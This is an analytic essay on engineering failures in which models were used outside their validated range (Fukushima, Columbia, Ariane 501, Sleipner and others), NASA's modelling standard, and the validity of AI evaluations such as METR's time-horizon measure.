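| Date | Highest water level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide at Onahama after the 1960 earthquake in Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method |
| April–May 2008 | 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1 to 4; 15.7 m at the south of the site | 1896 earthquake moved to the trench off Fukushima |
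| From December 2008 | 9.2 m | Proposed model of the Jogan earthquake of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | 2002 method with newer sea floor and tide data |
| 11 March 2011 | About 13 m near the shore; up to 15.5 m around Units 1 to 4 | Estimates from the flood marks |

TEPCO raised equipment at the seawater pumps in response to the 2009 figure, which had changed by 0.4 metres because of better maps of the sea floor. A possible increase of almost 10 metres from a different earthquake was still awaiting study. Even in the Jogan calculation, where the reactor buildings stayed dry, the water reached over 5 metres above the ground at the pumps.

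The trial calculation was less accurate than its closest result suggests. Its 15.7 metres was close to the 15.5 metres that the real flood reached around Units 1 to 4, but at the pumps it gave 9.3 metres and the tsunami was about 13. The calculation correctly showed that the sea could flood the plant, but it assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that occurred.

### Who knew, and when

After seeing the results, TEPCO's management decided that the assumptions about the earthquakes needed review. In June 2009, TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study them. The society was a natural choice because it had the expertise and its method was the accepted standard, but it had also left this earthquake off its list. In August 2010, TEPCO set up an internal group to study protective measures, but it built no temporary protection while it waited for the society.

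NISA knew about the 2002 result but never formally reviewed it, and TEPCO's legal design height was still 3.1 metres when the tsunami struck. In June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to leave out the Jogan tsunami. By the end of 2010, NISA had received earthquake reviews for three of the reactors, but the tsunami part of the reviews was not due until 2016.

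TEPCO told NISA about its trial calculations on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, at a meeting that a NISA official later described as perfunctory. For almost three years, the regulator had known the company's conclusion but not the calculation that cast doubt on it, an extreme case of uncertainty absorption. TEPCO published the figures on 24 August 2011, according to Japan Press Weekly (2011). As a government committee prepared to investigate the delay, TEPCO manager Junichi Matsumoto said, "In retrospect, it is true that we were too late" (*TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*).

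### Was the assessment credible enough to act on?

TEPCO had several reasons for waiting. Nobody had a record of a magnitude 8 earthquake in that part of the trench. The government's disaster council had considered the long-term assessment and declined to plan for it, in 2006 according to TEPCO and 2007 according to the IAEA. Other operators also used the civil engineers' method. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman said the trial had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The evidence on Jogan was also mixed, because TEPCO found tsunami deposits at two of its five drilling sites, both north of the plant.

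TEPCO also pointed out that Japanese scientists had not considered an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible there. This explains why nobody predicted the 2011 earthquake, but it is a poor defence of the design height, because in the trial calculation an earthquake of only about magnitude 8.3 was enough to flood the plant.

The parliamentary inquiry found that the direct causes of the accident "were all foreseeable", as quoted in Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly man-made disaster". The IAEA was more restrained, but concluded that the 2002 method could have given conservative heights if TEPCO had used it with the government's assumption about the trench. The preface to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2016 revision describes the tsunami as higher than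 any previous assumption. It was higher than TEPCO had assumed for the plant, but not higher than the trial calculation.

Much of this dispute is about how probable a danger must be before a nuclear operator should act. Suppose TEPCO's managers had given the government's assessment only a 10% chance of being right, and that if it was right, the flood would come once in 1,000 years. The annual risk would have been 1 in 10,000, the level the IAEA suggests considering. TEPCO could therefore have had good reason to protect the plant even if it thought the assessment was probably wrong. An experimental study it presented in 2006 had put the annual chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but the company did not treat this as the actual frequency.

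The consequences of flooding also strengthened the case for acting. The shaking in 2011 exceeded the revised design values at three reactors without serious damage, because the structures were stronger than the design required. But while a wave slightly below ground level leaves the buildings dry, a slightly higher one can disable the generators and pumps together, an abrupt change that the IAEA calls a "cliff edge" effect.

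Courts have disagreed about whether the executives were to blame. In 2022, a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The Tokyo High Court overturned this on 6 June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. The Supreme Court ruled separately in June 2022 that the government was not liable, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). TEPCO has still had to compensate evacuees, but Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for such damage whether or not they were negligent.

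A court deciding whether managers must personally pay damages can reasonably require stronger evidence of danger than an engineer would need before sealing a door or moving a generator, so the 2025 ruling does not settle the engineering question.

It is also uncertain whether acting on the trial calculation would have saved the plant. Carnegie believed that a plant upgraded to the best international standards would have withstood the tsunami. But the trial calculation showed water just below the level of the buildings in front of Units 1 to 4, and deeper flooding at the northern and southern ends of the site. A sea wall built exactly to those figures might have protected the ends but let the real tsunami in from the front. The protection from watertight buildings and backup power on higher ground would have depended less on the direction of the water.

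The Tokai Daini plant, further south, shows that a modest precaution could help. In 2007, its operator raised the design height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres because of a tsunami scenario from the local government, and built up the wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, and the reactor shut down safely.

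## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases, starting with those in which nobody noticed that a model was being used outside the conditions it was validated for and ending with those in which people knew.

| Case | What engineers had validated | What left the domain | Who knew | Margin they relied on | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 (1996) | Guidance software, on Ariane 4 flights | Horizontal speed, which grew five times as fast | Nobody | A backup unit running the same program | Four years after the project dropped real guidance units from its simulations |
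| Sleipner A (1991) | A finite element program, in ten large studies | The mesh and wall thickness at the tricells | Nobody, though a checker had questioned the shape of the elements | A safety factor of 1.5 | The whole design period |
| X-43A (2001) | Pegasus models, for launches from about 40,000 feet | Air load near the speed of sound, about twice the usual | The team knew about the load but not about the errors in its models | Room for the control gain to rise by a factor of 2.5 | Two years after a Pegasus flight gave warning |
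| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | Deflection theory, for steady loads on heavier or stiffer bridges | Stiffness and weight, which let the wind move the deck | Reviewers knew the deck was unusually narrow but not what the wind would do | Strength against steady winds | Two years after the design review |
| Nicoll Highway (2004) | Method A, in stiff clay | The type of clay | The designers knew the walls were moving too far, and refitted the model | Spare strength in the walls and struts | About a year of warning signs |
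| Fukushima Daiichi (2011) | A tsunami simulation, against recorded waves | Where large earthquakes could happen | TEPCO from 2008, the regulator from four days before | About 4 metres between the predicted water level and the ground at Units 1 to 4 | Almost three years |
| Columbia (2003) | Crater, on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches | The debris, about 400 times larger | The analysts and their manager | Crater's tendency to overpredict damage | 16 days from launch to re-entry |

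Only the Columbia engineers were seriously short of time. On the other projects, people had months or years to find the problem, so haste can't be the general explanation.

The margins failed in different ways. Ariane 501's margin protected against random hardware faults and Tacoma Narrows's against steady wind pressure, which were the wrong dangers. At Sleipner, the margin was the right kind but too small. The true shear was about 1.9 times the calculated value (1 ÷ 0.53), so a safety factor of 1.5 would not have covered the error even if the strength formula had been right. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami was about 7 metres higher than predicted, but the ground was only 4 metres above the predicted level. The Columbia engineers had no measured margin for debris as large as the piece that struck the shuttle.

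### Departures that people accepted and departures that nobody noticed

The Ariane engineers needed a way to find a problem they didn't suspect. A more cautious manager or a clearer briefing would not have helped, because nobody on the project had a warning to pass on. Running the real guidance unit on Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have revealed the problem without anyone having to guess that horizontal speed mattered. At Sleipner, checking that the forces at the ends of every wall balanced the water pressure would have done the same.

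Boeing's analysts had already put the volumes of the Columbia foam and the test pieces on a slide, so more searching would have done little. NASA lacked a rule for handling a result so far outside the tests, such as treating the damage as unknown until someone had photographed the wing. TEPCO had also found its problem, but built no temporary protection while it waited for further study. Once people know that a model is being used outside its domain, the important questions are who has to act and what they must do until they have a better answer.

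The X-43A, Tacoma Narrows and Nicoll Highway fall between these two groups. Engineers knew that something had changed and thought they had allowed for it. In all three cases, they had already seen behaviour they hadn't predicted: a Pegasus rolled sharply, the bridge deck moved during construction, and the excavation walls bent too far. They responded each time, but carried on before anyone had shown that the response was adequate. A useful rule would be to stop work until the corrected model accurately predicts a measurement that nobody used to correct it, like the ball drop held back for validation.

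The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp. For example, Veritec's question about the Sleipner mesh was close to the real problem, and one more calculation would have put that case in the known group.

### Normalisation of deviance

One explanation of how people come to accept a departure is the *normalisation of deviance*, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger accident. Vaughan's *System Effects* applies it to both shuttle losses. Engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings or foam to come off the fuel tank. Each time either happened, they analysed the damage, concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly, and reported that to the people who approved the next launch. The shuttle kept returning safely, and the damage came to seem normal.

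Vaughan argues that the evidence was much less alarming at the time than it looks now. After a flight with damage, the next might have less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Damage beyond the accepted range came from such unusual circumstances that they didn't expect it to happen again. When damage appeared on flight after flight, engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one fix, a heat-resistant putty that engineers added to protect the O-rings. Because such fixes seemed to work, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

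Vaughan found that the engineers' idea of normal performance had shifted, though people often use her term, normalisation of deviance, for workers who get used to breaking safety rules. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations before the Challenger disaster were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Enforcing the rules more strictly would not have reversed the shift. NASA did stop flights for problems it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine.

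Challenger fits this account best, while Columbia fits it only in part. NASA had normalised the loss of foam, which helps explain why its managers were so calm. But nobody had used the Crater model during a flight before, so the engineers could not have grown used to extrapolating with it.

Nicoll Highway also fits in part, because the designers twice raised the alarm levels after the walls had exceeded them. The other cases fit poorly. The Ariane engineers saw no anomaly before the flight, and TEPCO had not experienced a series of unexpectedly high waves that it could have gotten used to. At Tacoma Narrows, the deck's movement did become familiar, but the state was paying for research into it and had ordered steel for a remedy.

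The idea is also hard to use as a warning. According to Vaughan, many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. NASA had to accept most of these anomalies or stop flying, and most did no serious harm. An anomaly that people have got used to is worth re-examining, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

### Failures leave reports and successes usually don't

All seven cases involve a model used outside its domain because they were chosen for that reason, so they can't show how risky extrapolation is. That depends on how many projects involved extrapolation in total, which can't be worked out from the seven inquiry reports. Seven disasters would mean a failure rate of 70% if engineers had extrapolated on ten projects, but 0.007% if they had done so on 100,000.

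The cases can't show that using a model outside its validated conditions makes failure more likely. Suppose that 90% of all projects do this in some respect, which is plausible if the National Research Council is right that virtually any new problem is an extrapolation. Then seven failures picked at random would all involve a departure from validated conditions about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), even if departures were harmless. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) similarly warns that investigators find time pressure or unclear responsibilities behind building failures, but usually don't know how common these are on projects that succeed.

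These cases can't show how often using a model outside its validated conditions leads to disaster, but investigators can still explain individual accidents. They reproduced the Ariane 5 failure by feeding the actual flight data to the software, and after the Columbia accident they broke a carbon wing panel by firing foam at it. Such tests show that a departure from validated conditions can cause a disaster, and how, regardless of how many other departures ended well.

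### The first shuttle flight

Some successful extrapolations do leave a record. During the fastest and highest part of re-entry on the shuttle's first flight, STS-1, in 1981, the air pushed the nose up harder than engineers had predicted. The shuttle used its body flap, a hinged panel under the tail, to hold the right angle. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, report that the flap had to deflect twice as far as expected. It was deflected about 16 degrees at nearly 24 times the speed of sound.

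The prediction came from many hours of wind tunnel tests, which work reasonably well for the shuttle at Mach 6 to 10. At Mach 24, the shock wave in front of the shuttle heats the air so much that its molecules break apart. The hot gas then expands more as it flows towards the tail, which lowers the pressure on the last fifth of the underside. With less pressure holding the tail up, the nose rises. The air in the wind tunnels never got hot enough for this to happen.

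As at Tacoma Narrows, the tests had left out a physical effect that became important in the new conditions. But the shuttle's engineers had considered this effect before the flight. Their data on it were too uncertain to justify changing the prediction, so they increased the error they allowed for. The flap could move far enough to compensate, and the shuttle landed safely. A single flight can't show whether they had judged the margin well or were lucky.

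The Columbia engineers assumed that their model overestimated the damage, so they lowered their estimate. The STS-1 engineers kept their estimate and allowed for a larger error, which is a better response when nobody has measured the effect.

### What hindsight adds

A table with one decisive variable for each accident makes the problem look easier than it was, because nobody knows before an accident which of the many possibilities will matter. The X-43A investigators had to consider 613 possible faults, and the Sleipner software checked several thousand locations.

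Even afterwards, it may not be obvious which variable caused the error. Engineers had flight data from STS-1 but debated for years whether the error came from the air's compressibility, friction or chemistry, and whether it affected the whole shuttle or mainly the flap. To find out, Brauckmann and colleagues tested small shuttle models in different gases. They compared the gases by their ratio of specific heats, which affects how the pressure falls as a gas expands. The ratio is 1.4 for ordinary air but about 1.14 for the hot air close to the shuttle.

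In tetrafluoromethane, a heavy gas with a ratio of about 1.15, the nose-up force rose by 0.027 to 0.029 on the scale engineers use, close to the 0.03 seen in flight. In helium, with a ratio of 1.67, the error went the other way. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, 1994) also pointed to the chemistry of the hot air, and its computer calculations came within 10% of the flap angles needed in flight. This work took more than a decade, although the flight data already contained the answer.

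Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. In at least 168 (42%) of the 401 failures that Terwel and colleagues took from a Dutch construction newspaper, people could have seen cracks or unusual bending before the full damage occurred. But sound buildings crack as well. If one building in 1,000 were going to fail, 42% of those cracked first, and 5% of sound buildings had similar cracks, there would be about 120 sound buildings with cracks for every cracked building that was going to fail. People do sometimes act on such signs, as they did at the Bos en Lommerplein, a Dutch shopping and housing complex, where they left the adjacent buildings after large cracks appeared in a concrete deck. Investigators found serious flaws in the structure, and the only losses were financial.

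Hindsight also affects how we judge the reasoning. If the foam had hit Columbia's tiles instead of a carbon panel, the shuttle would probably have landed safely. People might now regard the same briefing as sensible engineering judgement, although its evidence would have been just as weak.

Relying on what people wrote before the accident can help guard against hindsight. Boeing, in its slides, and TEPCO, in its trial calculation, both identified the decisive variable in advance. Condron's request for a wider deck at Tacoma Narrows is weaker evidence because he did not foresee the twisting.

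The objection is strongest for Ariane 501 and Sleipner A, where nobody had written down the danger. Wackers makes it at length about Sleipner. It is a good reason not to call those engineers careless, but broad checks could have found both errors without anyone knowing where to look.

### How common such failures are

Most structural failures have more ordinary causes than an unfamiliar physical effect. The best-known survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976), covers 800 failures reported by insurance companies. Terwel and colleagues report its conclusion that effective checking could have prevented many of them.

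Terwel and colleagues themselves compared 741 more recent Dutch cases from three databases and attributed about 90% of the failures to human error. The databases give very different pictures of what kind of error it was:

| | Newspaper reports | Confidential reports | Arbitration rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Design error | 16% | 65% | 34% |
| Construction error | 43% | 35% | 33% |
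| Combination of errors | 16% | – | 23% |

The confidential reports came mostly from building inspectors and structural engineers, who often caught mistakes before anyone built the design. In 84% of those cases there was no damage. Newspapers mostly reported on structures that had already failed. The share of design errors therefore depends heavily on who collects the cases.

Timber failures have a similar mix of causes. Frühwald's *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* attributes 41.5% of failures to poor or missing strength design, 14.1% to poor practice during erection and 12.5% to alterations on site. Designers caused about half of the failures, and people working on site caused about a quarter.

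Neither the Dutch nor the timber figures count models used outside their range separately. Terwel and colleagues include modelling mistakes among design errors, along with arithmetic mistakes, faulty drawings and missing calculations. They classed only about 15% of the newspaper cases as unusual designs. If design errors caused 16% to 34% of those, as in the newspaper and arbitration cases generally, unusual designs with design errors would account for about 2% to 5% of failures. This is a rough guess and not an upper limit, since a model of a familiar design can also be used outside its validated range, as happened with Sleipner A.

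Some failures of this kind may not count as errors. Terwel and colleagues classed certain failures of stainless steel in swimming pools as *force majeure* (events beyond anyone's reasonable control), because engineers had chosen the steel before most of the profession knew it was unsuitable there. Other failures are probably classed as poor checking. Sleipner A could fairly go in that category, because a hand calculation would have revealed the mistake. The same accident can involve both poor checking and a model used outside its range, so a low count of one doesn't prove that it is rare.

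The Dutch data allow one comparison with projects that succeeded. Homes account for 55% to 60% of spending on new buildings in the Netherlands but only about 40% of the failures. Terwel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because builders often put up many similar houses, and repetition makes mistakes less likely. If so, staying close to past experience makes failure rarer. But homes may also fail less often because their floors and walls are thicker than strength alone requires, to keep out noise and cold. The data could also undercount failures in small houses, since many never reach a newspaper or an arbitrator.

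## What engineers changed: stating a model's limits and reporting them with the results

NASA often builds only one vehicle of a kind and can rarely test it in real flight conditions, whereas housebuilders can stay close to past experience by repeating similar designs. NASA's engineers therefore depend on models more than engineers in most other industries do, according to its handbook on models and simulations (NASA, 2026). Because the agency could not simply forbid extrapolation after the Columbia accident, it wrote a standard, NASA-STD-7009, which tells engineers to record a model's limits and to warn managers when a result lies outside them.

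### From the accident report to the standard

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions behind the damage analysis to the people running the mission. NASA's administrator appointed an executive group, the Diaz Team, to work out which of the board's findings applied to the whole agency. In Action 4, issued in January 2004, the team told NASA to write a standard for developing, documenting and operating models. The team wanted software that stops users from entering values outside a model's range, and a way for users to report results that look unrealistic.

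Work on the standard began in May 2005. Two months later, a group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight reported that NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on new models without clear objectives or explicit plans for validating them. The models fed into one another, so errors in one would carry into the next, and engineers had paid little attention to this. NASA was repeating some of the habits that had caused its earlier problems.

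NASA found that no US federal agency had such a standard, according to Blattnig and colleagues. Professional societies had published guides, but these set no binding requirements and dealt mostly with developing models rather than using them. NASA issued an interim standard in December 2006 and the first permanent edition in July 2008. Because the standard had to cover every kind of model, it mainly set out what engineers must report and left the methods to specialists.

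Revision A, in July 2016, reorganised the requirements and updated the parts on risk and credibility. Revision B, in March 2024, added requirements to track a model's known defects and to assess the risk of relying on its results.

### Five statements about a model's use

The standard's central step is to compare what someone wants to do with a model and what its testing supports. The 2026 handbook has an appendix on the five statements that engineers make along the way. The right-hand column applies them to Crater, the program that predicted the damage to Columbia's tiles:

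| Statement | Meaning | Crater in January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the developers build the model for | Estimating tile damage from small debris |
| Permissible use | What the organisation allows once testing is finished | Pieces of up to 3 cubic inches |
| Proposed use | What someone now wants to do with it | A piece of foam of about 1,920 cubic inches |
| Accepted use | What the organisation agrees to after comparing the two | None, unless managers chose to go ahead anyway |
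| Actual use | What the engineers finally do with it | Predicting the damage, then lowering the prediction by judgement |

If the proposed use of a model goes beyond its permissible use, managers can narrow the proposed use or "proceed at risk". NASA defines an accepted use as one for which the model is sufficient, in an appendix that also lets managers accept a use that exceeds the model's capabilities. Someone who later reads only that a use was "accepted" cannot tell whether the model was sufficient or managers chose to proceed at risk.

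The word "limits" is similarly ambiguous. In the 2008 edition, a model's limits of operation were the range in which testing supported its results. In the 2024 edition, NASA uses "M&S limits" (for models and simulations) to mean the much wider range in which the model works at all. Crater's equation gives an answer for a projectile of any diameter, so the Columbia foam was arguably within Crater's limits in the new sense, though far outside its domain of validity. The handbook still defines "limits of operation" in roughly the old way, so an engineer who tells a manager that a run was "within limits" should explain which definition they mean.

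The handbook's cover gives an approval date of 3 February 2026, but its revision log gives 24 September 2025, and most of its pages are still marked "DRAFT". The signature page confirms the February date, so the "DRAFT" labels are probably left over from editing. The handbook is guidance, and engineers don't have to follow it.

### Scores and warnings

Managers decide how strictly to apply the standard by rating how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the model. They should comply fully when a model could contribute to a death and there is little other evidence to check it against. Even then, compliance is mandatory only if a directive from the programme, project or office requires it.

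Engineers then rate the model and its results on eleven factors, usually from 0 to 4. Five concern how the developers built and tested the model, and six concern how the analysts used it. For validation, a 4 means every output agrees with measurements of the real system over its full operating range. A 2 means at least some important outputs agree with tests on a similar system. A 1 means the model's design is sound on paper, and a 0 means there isn't enough evidence to judge.

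The 2008 edition weighted parts of the score, but NASA now advises against combining the factors. This is sensible, because a model that scored 0 for validation and 4 on four other factors would still average a respectable 3.2.

When engineers use a model outside its permissible uses or its domain of validity, they must attach a warning to the results. It has to name the limit they exceeded, by how much, and what this does to the results. Their report to decision makers must also include:

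- an estimate of the uncertainty, in numbers or words, or a statement that they have none
- the ratings, and how far each falls short of the level the project set for itself
- any assumptions of the model that the analysis violated
- the findings of any technical reviews
- the training and experience of the people who built and ran the model
- the reasons for accepting the remaining risk

NASA sets no minimum rating and does not require a technical review. It recommends, but does not require, that the report include dissenting opinions.

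### Crater under the standard

Had the 2024 standard applied in January 2003, the engineers would have had to put roughly the following in their report on the tiles:

| Required item | What they would have had to write |
|---|---|
| Limits exceeded | Volume, 640 times that of the largest test piece on their estimate, and diameter, 16 times that of the widest test cylinder |
| Effect on the result | Unknown, because nobody had fired foam of this size at a tile |
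| Violated assumptions | The equation leaves out the dense bottom layer of the tile |
| Uncertainty | A range of depths, a description in words, or an admission that they had no estimate |
| Experience | The analyst had formal training but had used Crater only twice before |
| Reviews | The most experienced tile engineers had not checked the interpretation |
| Accepted risk | Why it was reasonable to rely on the result without photographs of the wing |

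The ratings would have been low. The following scores are a rough attempt made with hindsight, and another assessor might change several of them by a level:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 2 for small debris, at most 1 for this foam | The tests stopped at 3 cubic inches |
| Match between proposed and permissible use | 0 or 1 | Nobody had used Crater during a flight before |
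| Quality of the inputs | 1 or 2 | The size, speed and angle came from launch video |
| Treatment of uncertainty | 1 | The engineers described their doubts in words |
| Sensitivity of the result to its inputs | 0 or 1 | They knew that small changes in energy could matter, but not how much |
| Technical review of the analysis | 0 | There was no review by the experienced tile engineers |

The validation row shows a weakness in the method, because engineers rate a model's validation before releasing it, against its intended use. In January 2003, Crater would therefore already have had a validation rating of 2, based on small debris. A manager would also have had to read the rating for the proposed use to learn that the 2 did not apply to this piece of foam.

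Even so, the standard would probably have improved the briefing. The Boeing slide gave the two volumes only in its last lines and did not explain what the difference between them meant for the result. The standard would have required the engineers to explain this. It would also have required a separate warning about the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, because the engineers had calibrated the equation for those panels with small cylinders of ice. The briefing gave the panels little attention, and a written warning would have made them harder to overlook.

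But much of what went wrong could have happened anyway. The engineers believed that Crater overestimated the damage, so they might have written "conservative" where the table has "unknown". They made essentially that claim in the title of their slide. Under the standard, the analysts themselves judge the effect of exceeding a limit, unless the project arranges an independent review.

The standard also deals mainly with models, but the fatal mistake was a judgement that overruled a model. NASA does require engineers to record adjustments they make to a model's results, based on past experience, to allow for uncertainty. Lowering Crater's prediction might count as such an adjustment. Recording it would have made it visible to managers, but would not have shown that it was wrong for the panels. A list of exceeded limits would also not have revealed that the foam could break a panel by bending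 it, an effect the equation did not include.

A complete report would still have depended on the mission's managers to act on it. The standard would not have stopped Don McCormack from cutting a forty-minute briefing to three minutes for the Mission Management Team. Even if the full warning had reached the team, its members could have read it and accepted the risk.

The accident board had made a stronger recommendation, quoted by Blattnig and colleagues, that NASA set damage thresholds "that trigger responsive corrective action, such as on-orbit inspection and repair". Under such a rule, a prediction of damage deeper than the tile could have led to an inspection of the wing without the engineers first having to prove the need for one.

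### Changes after the other accidents

Most of the changes after the other cases added a test or calculation for the new conditions, such as the hand calculations and full-scale tests for Sleipner's second base and the separate simulation for the X-43A. Designers of long suspension bridges began routinely testing models in wind tunnels. After Ariane 501, the inquiry board called for complete tests of the flight system with realistic trajectory data and as much real equipment as possible.

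Testing a model under the new conditions can expose an error that nobody suspects, but a stated limit helps only if someone knows that the model is being used outside it. Under NASA's standard, Sleipner's engineers might have given themselves the top rating for the match between proposed and permissible use, which goes to uses "nearly identical" to earlier ones, because they had used the same program in ten large studies and saw nothing unusual about this one. The part of the standard most likely to have caught their mistake is its advice to check the numerical accuracy of the solution every time someone uses a model.

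The Ariane engineers might have benefited more from the standard, which requires developers to record a model's assumptions, the reasons for them and their consequences. A recorded assumption that horizontal speed would stay as low as on Ariane 4 would have given the Ariane 5 team something to check. But the engineers would first have had to recognise that the guidance software contained a model of the flight.

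### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence of how well the standard works. When the first edition came out, Blattnig and colleagues acknowledged that its credibility scale "has not been used", and they recommended collecting data on how well it worked and what it cost. The handbook's account of its origins describes trials on four projects, including models of the Orion capsule landing in water and of a Mars lander's powered descent. The trials produced advice, such as using consistent terms and defining how accurate a model needs to be, but they did not compare the decisions managers made with and without the standard.

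Other evidence is indirect. NASA notes that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adapted several of the standard's ideas for models of medical devices. This suggests that other engineers find the ideas useful, but it doesn't show that the ideas prevent mistakes. The handbook also cites a study that linked surgical checklists to fewer deaths and complications, but a checklist is a different kind of tool, so the result may not carry over to reports about models.

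Counting accidents won't soon show whether the standard has helped. Suppose it halved the chance of losing a crewed spacecraft, from 1 in 50 flights to 1 in 100. The chance of flying 50 times without a loss would rise from 36% to 61%, so even a perfect record over 50 flights would be weak evidence that the standard had helped.

Blattnig and colleagues proposed a database recording how large models' errors were, and what caused them, before engineers adjusted the models to fit the measurements. Engineers could use it to check whether results with low ratings are actually less accurate.

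The ratings can become paperwork. Of the 49 requirements in the 2008 edition, 33 began with "shall document", and engineers could comply with twelve of these by stating that they had not done the work. This leniency makes sense because a team with a spacecraft in orbit may not have time to estimate the uncertainty, and a manager is better off reading that no estimate exists than assuming that one does. But a project can meet every reporting requirement and still rely on a model that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions.

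More paperwork can also make an important warning harder to notice. The handbook's detailed risk checklist has more than 70 rows, one of which covers exceeding the model's limits. If an engineer fills in every row and gives each the same prominence, the crucial one may be as easy to miss as the warning on the Boeing slide.

Low ratings could also come to seem normal to managers, as foam falling off the tank did, if many important analyses have them and most flights go well. The top validation rating requires measurements of the real system in its real environment, which NASA often can't get before a new vehicle flies.

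## What AI evaluations measure and what they are used to predict

Few, if any, tests of AI systems would earn the top validation rating under NASA's standard. An *AI evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers, governments and forecasters use the scores to predict what the system will do in real use, but researchers have only recently begun to compare those predictions with what happens.

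AI researchers call the AI system itself a "model", but the counterpart of Crater or deflection theory is the evaluation together with the reasoning used to make predictions from its score.

### From a score to a prediction

An evaluation becomes a prediction in four steps:

1. Researchers choose tasks, such as finding the fault in a computer program.
2. They decide what counts as success, and often write another program to mark the answers.
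3. They run the AI system on the tasks and combine the marks into a score.
4. Someone uses the score to make a claim about the system at work, for instance that it could do a programmer's job for a day.

Checking that an evaluation's marking program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones resembles verification. Validation means comparing what the evaluation is used to predict with what the system does outside the test. An evaluation can run almost automatically once the tasks exist, but validating it requires people using the system for real work, a fair way to judge the results and, ideally, a comparison group working without the system.

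Nobody seems to have counted how often this has been tried, but researchers who tried it found little earlier work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) calls the link between test scores and help in a physical laboratory understudied. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) calls the evidence on its own question thin.

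A score can also mislead about the ability it is supposed to measure. A *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its developers intended. A set of puzzles meant to test reasoning lacks construct validity if a system can pass by reproducing answers from its training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that unnoticed problems with construct validity can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poorly grounded policy. It includes a checklist to help developers avoid these problems.

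A benchmark that measures an AI system's programming ability well may still be a poor predictor of how much work a company will get done with it. How well the benchmark predicts this depends on *external validity*, the extent to which results found under test conditions hold in other conditions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known prediction from AI test scores comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed describing a system by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

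METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and b to fit the results, which is a form of calibration. For example, if h is 2 hours and b is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

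The tasks limit what the horizon can predict. They mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can mark. The people whose times set the scale were new to each task, so METR compares them to freelancers or new staff. It warns that a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers other tasks, such as driving and using a computer through its screen and menus. It reports that horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates but differed greatly in length.

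Many people use the graph of these horizons to make much broader predictions. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, called the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### Where the long tasks run out

In January 2026, METR introduced an expanded set of 228 tasks, only 5 of which took people 16 hours or longer. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the estimate.

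With five tasks, the result depends a lot on chance. If a system can solve exactly half of all tasks of that length, it would solve at least four of five randomly picked tasks about 19% of the time, and at most one another 19% of the time. Running each task six times helps less than one might expect, because a system often solves a given task every time or never. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

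The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

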